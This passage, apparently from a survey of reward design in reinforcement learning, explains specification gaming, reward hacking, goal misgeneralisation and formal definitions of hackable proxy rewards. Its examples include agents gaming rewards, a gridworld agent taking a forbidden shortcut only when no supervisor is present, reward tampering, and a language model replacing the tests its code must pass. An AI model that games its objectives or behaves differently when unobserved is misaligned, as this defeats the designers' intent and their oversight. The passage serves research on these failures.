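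- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state in each round, then receives a reward of −1 in the instrumental state and 100 at the goal. Its average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97.

Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, and leaves the other two rewards unchanged.

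| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moving on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Staying in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in the instrumental state | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under the proxy is the worst possible under the true reward, even though the hint is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. In this example, any hint that makes the instrumental state worth more than about 0.99 has the same effect.

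Marklund and colleagues express the confusion as a blend:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

β is the degree of conflation. The proxy may also be multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. In the example, the value of the instrumental state is about 97 points above that of the common state. With β = 0.03, staying in the instrumental state earns a proxy reward of 1.94 per step, while always moving on earns about 1.00, so a proxy that is 97% correct still leads the agent to stay in the instrumental state. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy provably earns an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

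Potential-based shaping can use the same values safely because it rewards a change in value. With value as the potential, moving from the common state to the instrumental state earns a hint of about 97, staying there earns nothing more, and the reward of −1 per step still applies. The agent loses these points on its way back to the common state. The faulty proxy instead rewards the agent for the instrumental state's value on every step it stays there.

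According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is vulnerable to this confusion when the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often and can easily linger in a state with high value but low reward. They imagine an AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. The patient starts by resisting the urge for a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the reward includes credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

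Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where it had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its reward function came from a network trained on human judgements, and the agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. People easily mix reward with value in such judgements, because they choose partly by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a common method of learning rewards from people's choices recovers the value of each state instead of its reward.

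Their theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example. They expect the same problem in more complex environments but consider their definition of conflation too restrictive to cover most real ones. The bicycle's hints, for instance, had a different fault because they rewarded movement towards the goal rather than the value of a position.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

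Sutton and Andrew Barto advise in their reinforcement learning textbook that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues point out that the two don't always follow their own advice, since one of their examples adds a bonus to the reward to make the agent explore. In the experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent, 97% of the participants added hints that the agent didn't need.

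Besides mistakes in the task itself, Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting. A reward function is overfit if it does better than an alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer used, but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. The term comes from supervised learning, where an overfit network does well on its training data and poorly on new data.

The researchers tested this partly by ranking 5,196 reward functions under different training conditions. Each function set four rewards to values chosen from nine options between −1 and 1, and the researchers left out functions that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents with each function for 2,000 episodes. A second comparison used 107 participant-written functions that worked in at least the easier placements of food and water. It included three algorithms based on neural networks: PPO,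 A2C and DDQN (a variant of DQN).

| Training conditions compared | Reward functions | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Large and small learning steps | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

If there are no ties, this correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order under both conditions, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.04 therefore means that 52% of pairs are in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. For PPO and A2C, the best reward function was the task reward with no hints.

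Some individual differences were large. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. In 1,000 further runs with this function, the agent averaged 2 to 10 steps without hunger per 200-step episode with γ = 0.99, and 43 to 51 with γ = 0.8. As with the rankings, part of this gap may reflect slower learning.

Participants also often submitted a reward function that did worse in later tests than another they had tried. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier placements, and retrained agents on all their functions using standard versions of the three neural-network algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a function they had tried but not submitted did clearly better with at least one algorithm. One participant had tried a function that averaged about 28 steps without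 hunger per episode with DDQN, but submitted one that averaged 0.2.

The test behind the 68% was fairly easy to fail. Another reward function counted as clearly better if it led by only four steps per episode with just one of the three algorithms. The test also replaced the settings each participant had chosen, so the submitted function may well have been the best one for that participant's own agent. The result is more troubling for researchers who compare algorithms. If they tuned the reward with one algorithm, another may do worse only because the hints don't suit it. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

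### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Trial and error requires the designer to train an agent for every change. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a quicker check in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task watches several recorded behaviours and ranks them in pairs. A program then calculates the return of each behaviour under the proposed reward function and compares the two rankings:

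coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Booth and colleagues used the same measure of correlation on different data.

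The four options in Knox's driving example are success, staying idle, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. The returns order five of the six pairs as the person prefers but rank the gamble above staying idle, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Potential-based hints leave the coefficient unchanged if the compared behaviours start from the same conditions, so a designer can add these safe hints without causing a false alarm.

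The result depends on which behaviours the person ranks. Suppose the bicycle's designer ranks three rides from best to worst: one reaches the goal, one falls halfway there and one falls at the start. The faulty reward gives them 1,000, 500 and 0 points, which matches the designer's order, so the coefficient is 1. A fourth ride that makes 20 loops before falling earns 1,200 points. If the designer ranks it between the halfway ride and the immediate fall, two of the six pairs are in the wrong order and the coefficient drops to 0.33. But a designer who hasn't thought of circling won't include such a ride. Muslimani and colleagues recommend generating varied behaviours with agents partly trained on different reward functions, which may produce rides that nobody imagined.

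In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning compared pairs of reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. They had to choose the function in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded behaviours. They picked the one that produced the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they found the work less demanding with it. The "expert" ranked the behaviours only by the number of steps without hunger, so the ranking contained none of the mistakes or inconsistencies of a real person's judgements. Participants also chose only between finished functions.

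Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 other practitioners to tune a reward with eight weights. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing attempt in each. All participants saw 15 of these pairs and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, updated after every change to the weights.

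The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, the agents landed on the target in 63% of test runs with the coefficient and 20% without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five participants, that is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

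Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times without it. They did not have to look for missing terms, because the researchers supplied all eight and assumed these were enough to describe a good landing.

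## Strategies that designers did not foresee

Unlike the participants in the Lunar Lander test, most designers have to find the terms of a reward themselves, and they often learn that one was missing only when a trained agent does something strange. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets an objective as written without producing the outcome the designer wanted, and its authors had collected around 60 examples by April 2020. When the objective is a reward, many people say reward hacking instead, although the forum essay *Reward Function Design* notes that the term's meaning has drifted. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox and four co-authors object to both names for implying that the agent is at fault when it correctly optimises a flawed reward.

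### What the designers overlooked

In many of these cases, the designer overlooked that a measure can rise without any progress towards the goal. The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark of racing games. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing quickly (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

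People who are trying to win the race usually hit more targets as they cover more of the course. This correlation failed only when an agent that was not rewarded for finishing searched for ways to score points. Anyone looking only at the benchmark scores would have rated this agent above the human racers. OpenAI suggests that an agent trained to imitate people would have finished the race, because nearly all human players try to. The agents that tipped the brick and rode the bicycle in circles exploited the same kind of gap between the reward and the intended task, as does a language model that replaces the tests its code has to pass.

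Other designers overlooked a flaw in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. They trace the problem to a false assumption about how the world works, and argue that it matters outside simulators because designers make such assumptions about real systems too. A program that manages road traffic, for example, could exploit a software bug in the routing equipment that its designers didn't know about. Irpan mentions a case from real hardware, in which a genetic algorithm designed an electronic circuit. The circuit needed a logic gate that wasn't connected to anything, presumably because the gate affected its neighbours in a way that a circuit diagram leaves out.

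A designer can also overlook the rule that ends an episode. In the room-navigation story, the agent could end the episode without a penalty by leaving the room. Suppose the agent loses an average of 1 point per step while wandering and needs 30 steps to find a reward of 10. Its return is then −20, while leaving at once gives 0. A penalty of 25 for leaving would make searching the better choice for this agent. But an agent early in training that would wander for 100 steps and find nothing would still do better to leave.

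In another story, a friend of Irpan's was training a simulated robot arm to reach for a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and nothing held the table in place. The arm learned to knock the table over by slamming it, which moved the target point to the end of the arm. The designer had assumed that the table would stay still and that the arm would have to move to the target to reduce the distance between them.

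Irpan heard the stories about the room and the table from other researchers and had not seen videos of either, though he found both plausible. OpenAI's account of the boat is first-hand.

Krakovna and colleagues extend the idea of a movable target to the reward itself. A reward function has to be stored somewhere, on a computer or in a person's head, and an agent in the real world might be able to change it, which they call reward tampering. For example, a hypothetical navigation app could raise its users' satisfaction by giving good directions, or by nudging them to choose destinations that are easier to reach.

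### A robot hand, a nail and a hammer

Irpan gives another second-hand example, from a researcher's talk. The researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The first reward measured how far the nail went in, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the hand, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

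The story includes no numbers, so the following ones are invented to show what the repair did. Driving the nail all the way in earns 10 points, and picking up the hammer earns 2. The last column shows the effect of a hypothetical further repair that gives 3 points for still holding the hammer at the end.

| Strategy | Nail depth only | With 2 for picking up the hammer | With 3 more for still holding it |
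|---|---|---|---|
| Punching with an empty hand | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Throwing the hammer at the nail | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Punching with the hammer in the fist | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Hammering | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Hammering ties with at least one other strategy for the top score in every column. Training then tends to find whichever of the tied strategies is easiest to learn. Each repair puts hammering ahead of the strategy the researcher has just watched, but doesn't break its ties with other strategies.

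Training also reveals the loopholes one at a time. While punching earns the full score, the hand gains nothing by trying a throw, so the researcher doesn't find out that throwing works until punching no longer earns that score. After each repair, the search starts again among the remaining strategies, which nobody has listed.

A designer can sometimes close several loopholes at once by asking why the unwanted strategy was bad. If punching was bad because it would break a real hand, a penalty for force on the fingers rules out both kinds of punching without mentioning the hammer. It would still allow throwing, but the designer may not mind that if the nail goes in and nothing breaks. Describing the result more completely can also help. For the stacked bricks, Krakovna and colleagues would require the red brick to have its top face above its bottom face and its bottom face aligned with the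 top of the blue brick. They add that designers easily miss one of these conditions.

Repairs often work well enough. The robot in the apartment stopped circling after a single change. Knox and his co-authors found no blatant loopholes in published rewards for self-driving cars, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. But trial and error can miss subtler faults. In one racing game, the car was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, so it always tried to stay there, even where another path would have been faster.

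A designer also has to test the reward in situations that expose its faults. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that chooses driving situations for the designer to test a reward in. In experiments with a simulated designer, the program's choices led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by how difficult they looked. One of the useful situations was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. It looked easy, but the car crashed.

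### Telling a bad reward from other failures

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* suggests a test for whether the reward function causes a strange behaviour. The designer takes a recorded episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. The calculation should use the same discount factor and rules for ending an episode as training did, because either can change which version has the higher return.

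If the odd behaviour earns more reward than the intended one, the designer has to change the reward or the environment. For the robot that slid along the ground, correcting the simulator's physics may be easier than writing a reward that rules out sliding. A change is also needed when the two behaviours earn equal reward, as with circling and touring the apartment, because the reward then doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

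If the intended behaviour would earn more reward than what the agent does, the agent has failed to find it or failed to carry it over to new situations. Learning got stuck in this way for the simulated robot that moved on its back, which would have earned more by running upright. Irpan describes another example, in which a robot arm with two segments had to move its tip to a target. Its reward fell as the tip got farther from the target and as the motors worked harder. In one run, the network's random starting weights produced very large forces, and the arm learned to spin. Spinning scores worse on both counts than resting at the target, but to stop, the arm would have had to try several different actions in a row, and in that run it never did.

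Training again with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and exploratory actions, can also help show whether the reward caused a failure. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, with the same reward and settings, and three runs failed. The seven successful runs showed that the agent could learn the task from this reward. But repeated runs can't replace the comparison of returns, because an agent may also find a loophole in only a few runs.

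Irpan reports only that positive reward was too hard to achieve for the agent that left the room, so it's unclear whether the fault was in the agent's learning or in the reward. If a skilled agent could have found the reward of 10 in five steps, at a penalty of 1 per step, it would have earned 5, and leaving was a failure of learning. If even the shortest route took 30 steps, leaving was the best policy, and the fault was in the reward.

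### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also learn well from a correct reward and then pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralization, but only when the agent still has the abilities that the intended goal requires. The term doesn't cover failures where the agent gets stuck or acts at random in a new place.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places in new levels.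 The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In the new levels, collecting the coin earns 10 and missing it earns 0, so the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly. In training, however, going to the coin and going right led to the same place and earned the same points, so the agent did not need to distinguish them. Going right appears to be easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably.

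The share of coins collected can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by running into them on the way to the end of the level. It may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

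The failure in CoinRun closely resembles that of the pneumonia networks that relied on hospital tokens. In both cases, a cue accompanied the right answer throughout training but not afterwards, and more varied data helped. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar comparison with supervised learning. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore weak evidence that rewards are harder to design than losses, because training with a correct loss can fail in much the same way.

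People disagree about whether to call this a specification mistake. *Reward Function Design* separates it from specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition the designer of the CoinRun levels specified the task badly. Either way, the remedy is to change the levels, because changing the 10-point reward would not have helped.

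The table applies the comparison of returns to four cases. For CoastRunners, it sets the average human score at 100.

| Case | Return of the odd behaviour | Return of the intended behaviour | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | 120 | 100 | Faulty reward |
| Robot circling in the apartment | 0 | 0 | Incomplete reward |
| Robot moving on its back | Lower | Higher | Stuck learning |
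| Agent running past the moved coin | 0 | 10 | Goal misgeneralisation |

### Which failure is more common

In 2018, Irpan held that learning getting stuck is the more common failure. He based this view on failed runs, both his own and published ones. In one published experiment with ten random seeds, about a quarter of the runs ended with a reward close to zero.

Later work suggests that whether an agent exploits a faulty reward depends on how capable it is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agent's network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply. One explanation,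 from Krakovna and colleagues, is that a strong algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may end up closer to what the designer wanted.

None of this contradicts what Irpan saw with the algorithms of his time. Pan and colleagues chose faulty rewards on purpose, so their results can't show how often ordinary rewards are faulty. A collection of 60 examples can't show it either, because nobody knows how many projects it was drawn from. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states that many agents trained on hand-written rewards learn to exploit them, but it cites examples, not a rate. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that as algorithms improve, an agent is less likely to miss a loophole in its reward.

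### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and his co-authors put together eight checks for finding loopholes before training. They applied these checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined closely.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 publications |
| Does it rank episodes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
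| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
| Do trained agents show bad habits that it encourages? | No blatant cases, but at least one subtle one |
| Does it leave out something people care about? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count; penalties for crashes and for repair costs overlap |
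| Did the designers tune it by watching agents learn? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described their process |
| Does the publication leave out part of the problem, such as the discount factor? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign. Hints are a fault unless they are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and none of the eight closely examined publications with hints discussed such a guarantee. For example, one reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

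The second check takes little arithmetic. One of the rewards comes from the designers of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward gives 1 point for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car moves completely out of its lane, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and his co-authors calculated the undiscounted return for a car that stays parked, one that crashes halfway through a 1 km trip and one that arrives. They assumed that a moving car reaches 60 km/h and that the crash pushes it out of its lane.

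| Behaviour | Progress | Speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashing halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Arriving | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash, but this reward gives the crash 501 more points. The damage penalty would have to exceed 501 to correct the order. For 1,000 successful trips and one crash to score lower than staying parked, the penalty would have to exceed about a million.

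Discounting makes this problem worse. If the car drives at 60 km/h and takes ten steps per second, with γ = 0.99, the progress points are worth about 166 for the full trip and 158 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. The agent would then gain little from completing the second half.

Two rewards passed this check but failed the next one, on risk. One was for crossing an intersection, with 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out after 20 seconds returns −1. The order is right. To find how much risk the reward accepts, one looks for the probability p of a successful crossing at which driving and waiting are equally good:

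0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

A car that crashes in about one of every six crossings (a success probability of p = 0.835) scores as well as one that never moves. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car can crash about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States are estimated to, and still score as well as one that never moves. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

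Knox and his co-authors acknowledge that a heavy crash penalty could teach a half-trained agent never to move, but they would solve this in training, either by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or by raising the penalty gradually to its true level. The results depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, though in the CARLA example, changing these is unlikely to make a drive that is certain to crash score lower than staying parked.

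Most of the checks take little effort because they don't require a trained agent. But the second check, like the rankings that Muslimani and colleagues use, covers only episodes that someone has thought of. A crash and a parked car are easy to think of, but hardly anyone would have predicted the boat's strategy in the lagoon.

### A reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes small worlds deliberately built with known loopholes. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells with two scoring rules. The agent trains on a reward function, but the researchers judge it by a performance function that it never sees, which also covers what the reward leaves out.

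One of the worlds is a simplified CoastRunners, in which a boat should sail clockwise around a track. Some tiles are marked with arrows, and the boat gets 3 points each time it enters one in the arrow's direction. It loses 1 point per step. On a track of eight tiles with an arrow on every second one, a boat that sails clockwise for 100 steps collects 50 arrow rewards, for a return of 50 × 3 − 100 = 50. A boat that spends the 100 steps moving off one arrow tile and back on collects the same rewards and has the same return. The performance function counts laps, so the first boat scores 12.5 and the second scores 0.

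Leike and colleagues point out that this reward is not potential-based. Giving each tile a potential would not fix it, because a full lap also ends where it began, so its hint rewards would add up to zero. The designer would have to include the number of completed laps in the state.

In another world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while the performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. One cell holds a bucket, and when the agent steps into that cell, it sees every tomato as watered.

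In a third world, a box is in the way of the goal. The reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, while the performance function also subtracts 5 or 10 points if the agent pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from. In a fourth, the reward function subtracts 30 points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the performance function always subtracts them.

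The researchers trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps in each world. In all four of these worlds, both earned high rewards but performed poorly. They moved back and forth on the boat track, stood in the bucket, pushed the box to where it couldn't be recovered, and took the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

The experiment also bears on Irpan's claim about learning getting stuck. The researchers had to tune the algorithms considerably to make them maximise even the visible reward, and they discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Without that work, more of the agents would probably have got stuck before they found the loopholes.

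In other worlds, the reward and the performance function are identical. One of these has a lake of lava whose edge shifts by a single cell after training. Both algorithms did badly there, and some agents ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall. Leike and colleagues see an important difference between these failures and the loopholes. An agent that learns to cope with the shifted lava earns more reward, so training on such changes improves its behavior, whereas an agent that leaves the bucket earns less, so further training makes that problem worse.

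Designers can't use the gridworlds to find loopholes in their own rewards, because the researchers had to know each loophole to write the performance function. The researchers acknowledge that such a suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. They also discuss the objection that the test is unfair, since nothing in the tomato world's reward indicates that the bucket is a trick rather than, say, a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent that sees only the reward can't tell which it is, so that information must come from another source, such as a person who looks at the tomatoes.

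## How closely a reward must match the intention

Even after a designer closes every known loophole, the reward usually still differs somewhat from what they want. Whether that difference is safe depends on which policies the reward ranks in the wrong order.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which expresses the intended objective exactly. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

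J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. Someone who switches from π to π′ sees the score rise while the result gets worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a higher proxy return can never mean a lower true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward is 3 for the attic and 1 for each of the other rooms.

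| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 3 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 2 |
| Attic and bedroom | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 5 | 3 |

Cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy (3 against 2) but lower under the true reward (1 against 2), so this pair of rewards is hackable. Now suppose the robot's only options are to clean any one room, the attic and the bedroom, or all three rooms. No option then scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the available policies as well as on the rewards.

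Small changes to the numbers can also determine whether a proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues show that if each room is worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms, but a proxy that rewards only the attic can. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5 together. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as together they don't outweigh any single detail that the reward includes.

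### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

So far, the robot has either cleaned a room or not. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the previously safe proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. This proxy gives a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, an average reward of 0.5 a day, and gives a robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, a reward of 0, even though the first is worth 0.5 a day to the owner and the second is worth 1.

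Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.) Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based hints preserves the ranking.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

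J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The visit count F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of cleaning each room. The true return is p₁ + p₂ + p₃, and the proxy return in the table is 3p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Suppose the robot cleans every room half the time, then raises p₁ to 0.6 and lowers p₂ and p₃ to 0.4. The proxy return rises from 2.5 to 2.6, while the true return falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

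Slightly changing a policy that gives every action some probability can shift its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. The proxy return and the true return are both weighted sums of these counts, so each rises in half of the directions. Unless the two halves are the same, some directions raise the proxy return and lower the true one. The halves are the same only if the two rewards rank all policies alike. If either reward is constant, its return doesn't change in any direction, so no shift can raise one return while lowering the other.

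The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Each of these sets contains policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Take the list "attic", "attic and bedroom" and "all three", and gradually lower the reward for the kitchen from its true value of 1. At 0, "attic and bedroom" ties with "all three", and below 0 it ranks higher. The proxy that sets the kitchen's reward to 0 is unhackable, and it isn't constant because it still ranks the attic alone last. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. If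 they do, any two rewards that aren't constant rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

The same paper extends the idea to simulators. A wrong model of how the environment responds can reverse the ranking of two policies, just as a wrong reward can, and this is nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is large.

### What a reversal costs

The theorem doesn't show how likely a reversal is or how much harm it does. A proxy that gives 1.01 for the attic and 1 for each of the other rooms still scores cleaning the attic on 50% of days (0.505) higher than cleaning the bedroom on 50.2% of days (0.502), so it is hackable. But the owner loses only 0.002 rooms per day, and the best policy under the proxy is still to clean everything. The proxy that gives 3 for the attic can do real damage if the robot's battery lasts only long enough for the attic or for both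 of the other rooms. The robot then cleans the attic, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

An error that is small everywhere has a limited cost. If the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε at every step, the two returns of any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The best policy under the proxy is therefore at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

worse than the best possible one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, in a task where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. If the proxy is 10 points too high in a single rare situation, ε is 10 and the limit becomes 2,000, which is no protection at all.

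Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy is hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that nobody would ever find. For example, a policy that solves climate change would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. They also note that in 2022, people could usually avoid reward hacking in practice with some care.

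*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this standard, the proxy that assigns 3 to the attic is not hackable when the robot has time for every room, because the policy that maximizes it cleans all three rooms and no reference policy has a higher true return.

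### Nine faulty rewards

To find out when a plausible but faulty reward does damage, Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for their four environments. The environments simulate road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane shoots at enemies over a river. The proxies had three kinds of fault:

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance.
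- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea.
- Scope: the proxy measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter.

They then trained agents whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Fault | Example | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
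| Ontological | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did less damage than wrong quantities, though nine proxies are too few to establish a rule.

The example of average speed shows that a damaging proxy can look reasonable, since fast traffic and short commutes both seem to mean little congestion. The agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. If 20 cars drive on the highway at 30 metres per second while one waits on the ramp, the average speed is 28.6. If the waiting car merges and all 21 slow down to 27, the average drops to 27. The agent therefore scores higher by leaving one driver stuck indefinitely.

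In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also added to the score. The proxy didn't match the true reward but was mostly harmless, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

Most of the proxy rewards, including some that led to reward hacking, were strongly and positively correlated with the true reward across 30 test runs. The exception was average speed, which was negatively correlated. A designer therefore can't conclude that a reward is safe just because it usually rises and falls with what they want.

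One of the five failures depends on whose intention counts. For the diabetes patient, the proxy was the health risk and the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit costs more than it saves if it takes more than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who can afford the insulin might well prefer the proxy.

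### When the true reward starts to fall

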